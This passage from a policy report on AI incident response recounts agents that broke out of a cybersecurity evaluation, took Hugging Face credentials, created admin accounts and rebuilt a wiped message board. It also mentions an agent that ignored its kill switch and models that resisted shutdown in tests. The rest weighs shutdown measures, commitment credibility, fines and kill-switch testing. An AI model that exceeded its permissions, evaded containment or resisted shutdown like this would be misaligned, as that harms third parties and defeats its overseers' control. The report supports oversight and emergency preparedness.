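| 50 | 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

OpenAI had several chances to act before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Incident response leaders didn't grasp what this meant. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation that later led to the breach. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

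A week later, the agents' activity overloaded and disabled an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet and exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed signs. In terms of the inequality, the detection on 27 June was early enough, but the wrong decision wasted the time it gave.

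Hugging Face ended the attack itself before anyone knew where the agents came from. This was hard because the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the same work would usually take days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

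The alert reached OpenAI on 19 July, almost six days after the attack had ended. On 17 July, its staff had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July when they compared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by then.

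Once OpenAI knew what it was looking for, it contained the agents quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It then blocked the evaluation from running. Shutting down the model took longer. Although OpenAI had full control of its own computers, it needed ten days after the alert to find every copy. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another saved version still in use.

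OpenAI also stopped every run on its research computers in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customers' products continued. The model that did most of the damage had no customers, so switching it off did not disrupt anyone outside the company.

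The damage was fairly small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents reached some records of search queries and five customer datasets, which seem to have been connected with the evaluation. But OpenAI's response did little to limit the damage. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and in the four and a half days they spent inside or around Hugging Face's systems, agents with a more destructive goal could have done much more.

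Most of the account of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI and the security advisers it hired. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but only of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That excludes the on-call decision in June and the shutdowns after 19 July.

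### How fast is fast enough

OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This allows about an hour between detection and a pause.

In the breach, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, had shared them with one another by 05:04, and first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07. A response that took an hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing the credentials, but it would have left ten hours to prevent everything that followed. The sharing was reversible, because Hugging Face could replace the credentials.

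OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors weren't running on the evaluations during the incident. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour while investigating the breach, when it already knew what to look for, and a new kind of failure would be harder to catch.

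Deciding within half an hour also requires someone who is awake and has permission to stop expensive work. OpenAI is building tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert, and hopes eventually to have fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Fully automatic shutdown would reduce the decision time to almost nothing, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive, because no human would catch them first.

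### From blocked accounts to cloud cut-offs

Responders have several measures to choose from, and the stronger ones interrupt more people who have done nothing wrong.

| Measure | Who can use it | What it interrupts | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The developer, or a company reselling the model | One customer's work | Checking the logs and the customer's identity |
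| Remove tools such as internet access | The developer, or the customer who connected them | Jobs that agents do; ordinary chat continues | Fixing and testing each tool's limits |
| Cut computing power | The developer or its cloud provider | Everyone's service slows, and long jobs may fail | Restoring capacity gradually and rerunning failed jobs |
| Return to an earlier model | The developer | Products that depend on the newer model's abilities | Repairing the newer model and retesting customers' products on it |
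| Shut the model down | The developer, by choice or under a government order | Every product built on the model | Finding all copies, repairing the fault, testing before restart |
| Cut off the operator | Cloud companies | Everything the operator runs there, related or not | The provider's agreement, and new accounts and credentials |

**Blocking an account** is quick, but it works only if the trouble comes through that account, and an attacker can open another one. Blocking can also affect the wrong people. When Hugging Face's responders sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters rejected the requests because they couldn't distinguish responders from attackers. Although open weights make attackers much harder to stop, they let the responders switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Hugging Face advises other companies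 to have such a model ready before an incident.

**Removing tools** leaves a model able to talk but not act. OpenAI took this step with its research models after the breach. The effect on customers depends on how they use the model. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or its programming tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software sent the task directly to the model, the task stops. An agent that checks hospital stock overnight would fail with no one there to restart it.

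**Cutting computing power** slows a system without stopping it, because fewer copies can run at once and each does less in an hour. It is most useful for giving investigators more time to work out what is happening. It is a poor choice when a single copy can do the damage.

**Returning to an earlier model** is the least disruptive measure for people who depend on the service, provided the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. In the July breach, it might have had the same fault. OpenAI's internal model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had weakened both models' safeguards for the tests, so the breach doesn't show whether the version customers were using had the fault. Still, a developer should test the earlier model for the fault before moving customers to it.

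A full shutdown ends the developer's own use of the model, if the developer can find every copy. Leading AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the most comprehensive test involved no significant harm and that clearer instructions largely removed the resistance. Even so, the off switch should cut the model off from its computers and not depend on the model to carry out a command.

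**Cloud companies** matter most when the operator can't or won't act, and for open-weight models running on rented computers. They can cut off a customer quickly once they know which one, but in the power-company example, identifying the customer took most of the time. Planners can shorten the search by agreeing beforehand with each large provider whom to call, what evidence it will accept and how long it may take. Cloud companies can't shut down a copy running on the attacker's own computers.

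When the deadline is close or unknown, it is safer to start with a strong measure that responders can easily reverse, such as removing all tools, and relax it as they learn more. Starting with the mildest measure and moving up if it fails uses time on each failed attempt. If it takes two hours to apply a measure and see whether it has worked, trying all six in turn takes 12 hours, and responders with six hours left can try only three. A plan could make a strong, reversible measure the default and require a reason for choosing anything weaker.

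### Clearing up before restarting

Stopping a dangerous system doesn't remove the cause of the danger. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, which means eliminating the danger before anyone relaxes the containment. He argues that lifting containment without this step would bring back the original danger.

OpenAI contained the agents on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations two days later. The models were as inclined to break their limits as before, and they found other ways round within about a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with the help of keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Besides rebuilding the damaged service, OpenAI therefore had to search for anything else the agents had left behind,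 replace every credential they might have copied and change how the models behaved.

Hugging Face's recovery was simpler because it had no model to repair. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. It also checked that nobody had tampered with its public models or software packages. Malicious code in a package could have spread to everyone who downloaded it, many more people than the breach itself affected.

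Gruetzemacher suggests running restored systems in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone. OpenAI did something similar when it restored its research work case by case, under new rules on isolation and monitoring. For a commercial model, safe mode might mean chat without tools, which would let most users continue while customers who rely on agents wait. The restart test in the American agencies' guidance would then determine when the tools return.

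### When control is costly or impossible to regain

Gruetzemacher is mainly concerned with disasters much larger than the July breach. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He thinks planners should treat the two cases differently. When regaining control is costly, they need a plan for containment, neutralisation and recovery. When it is impossible, no response plan can help, so governments have to act beforehand to turn as many of these cases as they can into costly ones.

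He divides the costly cases by cause. People can lose control by accident, for example when many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which cut the connection automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If an AI system is intentionally working against people, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which higher officials approve each harsher step. Responders would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because an adversary may lie dormant until they relax.

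The measures come in three classes of severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The middle class includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. The most severe class includes shutting down electricity and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher would reserve this class for cases where people are about to lose control permanently.

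The July breach doesn't fit neatly into Gruetzemacher's division by cause. Hundreds of agents influenced each other in ways nobody had planned, which looks like an accident. But they also worked around the controls and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had wiped it, as an adversary would. He acknowledges that cases can overlap but doesn't discuss how responders would tell accident from intent, which they probably can't do in the first hours. It seems sensible to trip the circuit breaker whatever the cause, then treat the system as an adversary when deciding whether to reset it.

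His rule for moving from one class to the next has a more serious problem. He suggests setting the threshold at roughly the damage that the harsher measure would itself cause. That keeps the response proportionate, but if officials count only the damage already done, they would act too late, as they would under the damage trigger in H.R. 9917. Suppose cutting off a cloud region would cost $2 billion. An incident that has cost $50 million so far, and has a one in ten chance of costing $100 billion more, already justifies the cut-off, because the expected further loss is $10 billion. This holds only if the cut-off would prevent most of that loss, which officials may not know either.

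Gruetzemacher wants safeguards that would make recovery possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless they regularly receive a code from computers that people control. Large power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override. A government would have to impose these built-in requirements years before an emergency.

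He calls such measures "politically tractable" compared with slowing AI development. That may be true of a manual switch in a power station, but it is harder to believe of a rule for every autonomous robot, which would have to cover manufacturers in many countries. He concedes that such measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely. He also wants backup power and stocks of food and medicine, so that a drastic shutdown would do less harm. These would also help in floods and wars, which probably makes them easier to fund.

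### What has to exist beforehand

A year before the breach, the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how ready governments and companies were. It found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Companies' safety policies differed in how they handled growing risks, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on 27 June 2026, when they had the evidence but no rule requiring them to stop.

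Somani and colleagues also doubt that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and software that detects malicious programs, would contain an out-of-control system. Containment could fail if the system gained control of a lot of resources before anyone noticed, and open-weight models make noticing even harder. Among other things, they recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly, that governments track large amounts of computing power, and that the law protect employees who report dangers.

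OpenAI has since promised some of this. It is writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The promises came after an incident and apply only to OpenAI.

Governments have a harder job, because they need to be ready for many kinds of emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a method that military and disaster planners already use. Planners usually rank risks by how likely and how harmful they are, then prepare for the worst. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, where experts disagree enormously about what is likely. They would collect a wide range of scenarios and ask which government capabilities would help in many of them. (A capability here is something a government can do, such as containing a model that is already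 in use.)

Researchers tried a method of assessing emergency response capabilities on four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI for biological weapons or for cyberattacks. Within each kind, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, including both intended and unintended harm. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and how much it would harm others.

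In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a gap in any one would make the response fail. Far fewer were indispensable in biological scenarios, and governments could partly rely on existing institutions in biological and cyberattack scenarios. In most cases, a government couldn't have used a capability in time without preparing beforehand.

The chances multiply, as with the three steps of a shutdown. If a response depends on 12 capabilities and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only 54% of the time. At 90% each, it works 28% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real failures tend to happen together. One absent official or one power cut can disable several capabilities.

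Mengesha and colleagues warn that their numbers are illustrative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, their own team gave the ratings, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. Another group might disagree about which capabilities are indispensable, and rating the other 52 might change the results.

Their pilot is more useful for showing how a government's aims affect which capabilities it buys. Under most of the rules they tried, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top, because nearly every scenario requires them. When they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, containing a model already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. A government that buys only what it expects to use often could end up able to coordinate a response but unable to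 stop the model.

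## Making the emergency plan credible

Officials may decide not to shut down a dangerous model even when they have the legal power and a working switch. By the time the model misbehaves, banks, hospitals and power companies may depend on it, and turning it off could do more damage in the short term than leaving it on. Developers know this when they decide how careful to be. The threat of a shutdown will make them careful only if it is a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others expect the government to keep even when doing so would cause harm.

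### Why a sensible government breaks its promise

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is houses on a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. Once the houses exist, though, paying for defences is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this and build anyway. The government makes the best choice open to it at each point, but still ends up paying to protect houses it never wanted built.

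In their model, what people do today depends on the policy they expect tomorrow. A government that plans ahead counts both the direct result of tomorrow's policy and the way that expecting it changes people's behaviour today. Once tomorrow comes, that behaviour is already fixed, so the government counts only the direct result and picks a different policy. The threat to shut down an AI model deters developers only by changing what they expect, and the government no longer counts that effect when it has to decide whether to carry out the threat.

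In an example with invented numbers, a developer can build its next model carefully or quickly. Working quickly earns it an extra 10 but raises the yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 25%. After a breach, the government can shut the model down until the developer repairs it, in which case the developer loses 80 and the public loses 60. If the government instead leaves the model running during the repairs, the developer loses nothing and the public faces an expected harm of 40.

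| After a breach, the government | The developer works | Public's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model running | Quickly | 25% × 40 = 10 |
| Always shuts the model down | Carefully | 5% × 60 = 3 |

Once a breach has happened, leaving the model running is better for the public, which then loses 40 instead of 60. A developer that expects this has no reason to be careful. If it expects a shutdown after every breach, working quickly adds 16 to its expected losses (20% of 80) and earns it only 10, so it works carefully. The public is better off if the government promises to shut the model down, even though the government would regret it each time it kept the promise. The developer works carefully as long as it thinks the chance of a shutdown after a breach is above 62.5%.

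The public also loses more from a shutdown as more customers build on the model. At launch, when few have done so, the loss might be 10, and the government would order a shutdown without needing to bind itself. A year later, the loss might be 60. A developer can therefore escape the threat by becoming indispensable, which it is already trying to do.

### Banks and their living wills

Governments have faced this problem with banks for decades. If lenders and large depositors expect a government to rescue a bank, they have little reason to check what the bank does with their money, so it can take bigger risks. Each rescue makes them more likely to expect another.

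After the crisis of 2007–09, in which the US Treasury put about $245 billion into banks, Congress tried to make it believable that the government would refuse to rescue failing firms. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest financial companies to write "living wills", plans for how the company could fail without damaging the rest of the economy. If ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can take over the failing company and wind it down. The Act also restricted the Federal Reserve's power to lend to individual firms in an emergency.

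The law professor Jeffery Zhang examined what became of these tools in *Too Scared to Use* (2026), which is separate from the paper on China by Zhang and colleagues. Between July 2012 and December 2023, 163 institutions filed 914 plans with the FDIC. In the early years, preparing them cost a company between $500,000 and $105 million a year. But in the panic of 2023, American and Swiss officials set their plans aside.

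Silicon Valley Bank had filed an emergency plan in 2022. Depositors began to run on a Wednesday in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday they had promised to protect every deposit, including the more than 90% that exceeded the insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve had offered emergency loans to the whole banking sector. The failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. A few days later Credit Suisse was collapsing. The Swiss regulator had described the bank's emergency plans a year earlier as "effective and ready to implement", but the authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, supported by $108 billion from the central bank and a government guarantee against losses.

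The first of Zhang's two explanations is that the tools deal with one company at a time, while a panic involves all of them. In 1933, after about 9,000 banks had failed, President Roosevelt restored confidence by having regulators review the whole system before banks reopened, and Congress created deposit insurance. In 2008, after help for single firms had not been enough, the Federal Reserve restored calm by lending to entire markets. Taking over one firm works when the trouble is confined to that firm, as it was with Continental Illinois in 1984, which had bought bad oil and gas loans, and with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, which 14 firms rescued with $3.6 billion.

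The second explanation is that officials won't try an untested tool during a panic. They can't tell in the first days whether the trouble will spread, rich and well-connected people are demanding a rescue, and a mistake could cause a recession. This explanation seems stronger, because Zhang counts Credit Suisse as an isolated failure, the kind living wills were designed for, and the Swiss still didn't use the plan.

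The best reply is that a plan can be useful even if nobody follows it to the end. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that preparation had put the Swiss authorities in a position to carry out their plan if they wanted to. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion in assets, was below the $250 billion at which Dodd–Frank requires a living will, but it had filed a plan under a separate FDIC rule. That plan included selling the whole bank, and the FDIC did sell much of it to another bank, but officials dropped the idea that large depositors would bear losses.

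Supporters also argue that writing a plan makes a company simplify itself. Zhang doubts that this matters much after the first few years, when the company only has to update an old document. For AI, the information in the plan could matter more. If OpenAI had been required to list every copy of its models, and every customer who couldn't work without them, it might have taken less than ten days to find the last copies after the Hugging Face breach. But an inventory doesn't deter anyone, so this argument supports living wills only as preparation, and they still fail as a deterrent.

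The comparison with AI is imperfect. Bank panics spread through fear, as depositors withdraw money because they think others will, while a flaw in an AI model spreads through shared code, training methods or agents that copy one another. But in the first hours, officials would face the same uncertainty about whether one developer has a problem or all of them do. If only one model is flawed, customers can switch to a competitor's. If several are, the competitor's may be no safer, and shutting them all down would cost far more than any plan for a single company allows for.

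### What AI developers promised and what they did

The promise to pause development that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 already had an exception. Mengesha notes that the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* quotes the company as saying it dropped the promise because it no longer made sense "to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

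Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this well. Stopping would have been a small sacrifice for Anthropic in 2023, when it was small and the models that would trigger a pause were some way off. The sacrifice grew as the models became profitable and competitors got closer. Anthropic changed its policy openly, before it publicly had to keep the promise, which is better than breaking it quietly. But a promise doesn't deter anyone if its maker can withdraw it shortly before keeping it would require a large sacrifice.

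Companies did stop some work later that year.

| When (2026) | What stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 1 July | Access to two Anthropic models | The US government, under export controls |
| July – August | Some of Anthropic's riskier training, for several weeks, and outside cybersecurity tests | Anthropic |
| August | Some OpenAI training, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | OpenAI |
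| September | Other training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |

Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped its internet restrictions on the 20th, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, leaving itself to judge when that was. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

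These cases show that a company will give up weeks of training, and sometimes a product, when its own systems alarm it. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached customers. OpenAI's framework required strong safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, so the company was at least partly keeping an existing commitment when it paused in August.

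The pauses can't show that a company would switch off a model that many people depend on. Customers could still use OpenAI's existing models while it delayed new ones. In the one case where customers did lose access, the government had ordered it, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives only export controls as the reason, not an emergency. The pauses also came when other companies had reason to slow down. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra if a competitor had been about to launch a better model.

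### Taking the decision away from the moment

Kydland and Prescott recommended fixed rules that are slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress set economic policy by rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. Their exception for emergencies is awkward here, because a shutdown rule would be used only in an emergency.

An automatic trigger avoids this by acting before officials can reconsider whether the response is worthwhile. For example, if an agent enters a computer system its operator doesn't control, the software could cut off the agent's tools without waiting for a decision. Triggers will sometimes fire by mistake. In the worked example, an automatic shutdown is still better for the public than leaving every model running if the chance of a false alarm is below about 12% a year. Above that, the harm from unnecessary shutdowns outweighs the benefit of the extra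 care.

Companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers. Mengesha points out that such triggers reveal what a company would sacrifice and take away its managers' freedom to decide, which is valuable when competitors or regulators are pressing them. False alarms also create pressure to relax the rule. The measurements behind a trigger need constant upkeep, or they become occasional checks that come too late to warn anyone. It seems best to start with automatic triggers for mild, reversible steps, where a false alarm does little harm, and leave full shutdowns to people.

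Those people should not work for the developer. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among lawmakers that would also apply to Anthropic itself. Under the bill, registered evaluators would examine developers and report an imminent catastrophic threat to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* explains that Commerce would then have to convince a federal judge, the only official who could suspend a model. The threat would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The judge has no stake in the model, but the procedure is slow. In the earlier power-company example, the agent destroyed the equipment after 30 hours, 42 hours before the evaluator's report would have been due.

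Independent decision-makers can still abandon an emergency plan because they fear the consequences of following it. The regulators who rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were independent of the bank, but they would have been held responsible for a recession. Under Dodd–Frank, the FDIC can take over a financial group only if the Federal Reserve's board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary all approve, so any one of them can prevent it.

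A plan could reverse this by making shutdown the default. An independent panel would decide only whether the model had breached its limits and whether the developer had shown that its repair worked. If hospitals or power stations needed the model to keep running, a named minister could overrule the panel, but would have to publish the reasons within a day. In the example, the developer would still work carefully if it expected ministers to overrule the panel after fewer than three in eight breaches.

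Lawfare's article proposes a different kind of body, modelled on the organisations that supervise American stockbrokers. Developers would fund it, and each would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. It could require every company to run the same safety tests, which would address Anthropic's complaint about unilateral promises. It looks less suitable for ordering emergency shutdowns, because the developers on its board would be judging a competitor and would know they could be next.

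### Money at stake

The government has less reason to back down from a fine than from a shutdown, because a fine takes money from the developer without cutting off any customers. In the worked example, a guaranteed fine of more than 50 after every breach would make the developer work carefully even if the government never shut anything down.

The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of up to $20 million a day punishes a company for defying an emergency order. It could make a company obey an order, but it doesn't help officials decide to issue one.

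The maximum fine may not even be large enough for that. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was taking in nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI did not confirm the figure. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day, and the maximum fine is a little over 10% of one day's revenue. Even at the $40 billion a year that news outlets had reported in August, the fine would be about 18%.

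A company that obeys an order loses less than the model's revenue, because it no longer pays to run the model. If running costs are half of revenue, then on the $70 billion figure, defying an order would be more profitable than obeying it for any model that brings in more than about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Open defiance is unlikely, because the company would lose customers and end up in court. Delay is more plausible, because the company could earn more than the fine for each day it spends arguing over what the bill's "as soon as practicable" means.

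The fixed fine also falls hardest on the wrong companies, the smallest ones. The smallest developer the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, about $1.4 million a day, so each day's fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a multiple of the system's daily revenue would treat large and small developers alike. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI, equal to 105 days of the American fine. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that New York legislators have proposed fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation of the state's AI safety law and $3 million a day after that. Thirty days at the higher rate would come to less than half a day of OpenAI's reported revenue.

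Some proposals would hold individuals responsible instead of companies. New York's bill would make a senior officer certify the developer's filings. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence includes up to 20 years in prison for breaking its prohibitions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but prosecutors would have to prove who decided what, and such a severe penalty could make staff reluctant to report mistakes. Prison is a much better fit for deliberate defiance of an order than for an accident.

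Fines can also be hard to collect, and bonds solve this problem. Mengesha suggests that developers put up money that they forfeit if they fail to act when a trigger they declared in advance is met. The government already holds the money, so it doesn't have to win a long court case or worry that the developer has gone bankrupt. The bond has to be larger than what the developer would gain by ignoring the trigger. If a two-week shutdown affected a model that earned half of OpenAI's reported revenue, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in sales, so a bond of a few million dollars would be far too small. Someone independent also has to judge whether the trigger was met, or the government will be as reluctant to seize the bond as it was to order the shutdown.

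### Making a shutdown cheaper

The surest way to make a shutdown promise believable is to reduce the harm a shutdown would do. In the worked example, suppose a backup cuts the public's loss during a shutdown from 60 to 30. The government now prefers to shut the model down, because leaving it running would cause a loss of 40. It needs no rule or bond to force its hand, and the developer can see this.

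American regulators can let smaller banks fail because depositors know their money is insured and don't panic. More than 3,500 banks have failed since 1933, and the FDIC often takes over a failed bank on a Friday evening and reopens the business on Monday morning. For large banks, the FDIC plans to take over only the parent company and keep its subsidiaries operating. An AI emergency plan could similarly separate a service from the model behind it, so that a hospital's software would keep running on an older model or a competitor's while the developer withdrew the faulty one.

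A credible emergency plan needs a working backup as well as a contract clause. The backup must have enough computing power for everyone who moves to it at once, and the shut-down model's own computers could supply some of it. Each customer's software has to work with the replacement, which will be worse at some tasks. Somebody must decide in advance who gets priority if capacity runs short, and hospitals have a better claim than advertising agencies. Regulators could make developers pay for all this once a model passes a certain level of use, because growing dependence on the model weakens the government's threat to shut it down.

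The timing of a shutdown matters too. In 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt Bank in the middle of the working day, after it had received currency from its trading partners but before it had paid them in New York. Payments around the world stalled. Zhang thinks a plan with a fixed closing time might have prevented this. AI agents also leave work half done when they stop, such as a payment sent but not recorded. A plan should say how to finish or reverse those tasks and, if there is time to choose, schedule the shutdown for when few are under way.

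If the public pays for backups, developers can become careless, just as they can when emergency response is free. Backups also don't help with open-weight models, which have no central service to replace.

### Filing the promises in advance

Mengesha's registry would collect the promises of everyone who has to act in an emergency. An independent panel with rotating members would write the emergency scenarios. For each scenario, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what money or staff they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow one format, so that others could compare them and nobody could claim afterwards to have promised something else. The public could read the scenarios, but access to most plans would be restricted.

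In the power-company case, the developer's plan might assume that a cloud company will cut off a customer after a phone call, while the cloud company's plan might require a court order. Each plan looks sensible by itself, so without the registry nobody would discover the mismatch until the night of the attack. The registry's staff would see it as soon as both plans arrived.

Other fields already have parts of such a plan. International health rules oblige governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terminology during a crisis. Mengesha admits that AI is harder to fit into categories, and that regulators in other fields had decades of incidents to learn from.

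Living wills are a warning for the registry, because they are also plans on file. The registry would improve on them by including many organisations, so it could cover failures that involve several developers. It could also reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, and punish broken promises through the bonds. Mengesha thinks openness may greatly improve coordination even without legal force. That seems right for the phone call and the court order, where both companies want to cooperate but misunderstand each other. Openness alone seems unlikely to be enough when keeping a promise would cost a developer a billion dollars, so the registry would need the bonds in such cases.

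### Rehearsing the shutdown

Zhang proposes that regulators practise using the Dodd–Frank tools on smaller banks, where a mistake wouldn't cause a recession. Congress could lower the size at which the tools apply from $250 billion in assets to, say, $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 companies. Going much lower would be pointless, because small banks fail often and nobody doubts that the government will let them. Practice clearly sped up the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Fed took nine months to set up six programmes during the financial crisis, but two months to set up thirteen during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had the earlier ones as templates.

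The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness as Dodd–Frank because it covers only the largest systems. The first shutdown officials order would therefore be among the most expensive possible. Legislators could extend the act to mid-sized systems so that officials get used to ordering brief, limited stops.

There is less evidence about exercises designed for AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two in 2024 with companies and other agencies, and used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, that mostly covers how to share information about an incident. Companies hold their own exercises in private. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere working through scenarios in which a cyberattack cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI says it doesn't treat these scenarios as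 inevitable. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* also reports that the planning focuses on the political backlash and on educating members of Congress. That prepares companies to influence the laws that follow a disaster, but it doesn't establish how long a shutdown takes or which hospitals would stop working.

Discussing an emergency plan can't reveal a broken kill switch. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent didn't respond to its kill switch and got past several other safeguards, so staff had to stop it by hand. Only a live test is likely to find faults like these before an emergency.

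How often to test the switch depends on how often it breaks without anyone noticing. Suppose that changes to a developer's software break it unnoticed once a year on average, at random times, and that each test finds any fault and leads to its repair.

| Time between tests | Chance that the switch is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 37% |
| Three months | 12% |
| One month | 4% |
| One week | 1% |

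The rate is invented, but a yearly test looks too rare for software that changes every week. The most complex American banks file living wills every two years, and in that time a frontier developer would replace its models several times. A reasonable schedule might be a monthly test on a small share of traffic, plus another test whenever a new model goes into service. The developer could also rehearse twice a year with its cloud providers, largest customers and the government, and start at least one of these exercises at night without warning.

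Once a year, the developer should move all its customers to the backup for an hour, at a pre-announced time. Customers would complain, and some of their software would fail. But they would find out what depends on the model while the developer can still switch it back on, and officials would know how much disruption a real shutdown would cause before they had to order one.

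## Checking the safeguards from outside

A developer that cuts off its own model once a month learns whether the switch works, but everyone else depends on what the developer shows them. Regulators need evidence before they allow a release. Rivals need it too, because a company has less reason to be careful if it can't see whether its competitors are. Carlsmith's case for mutual restraint works only if each side has grounds to expect the other to hold back.

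### How a rule, a test and an ability come apart

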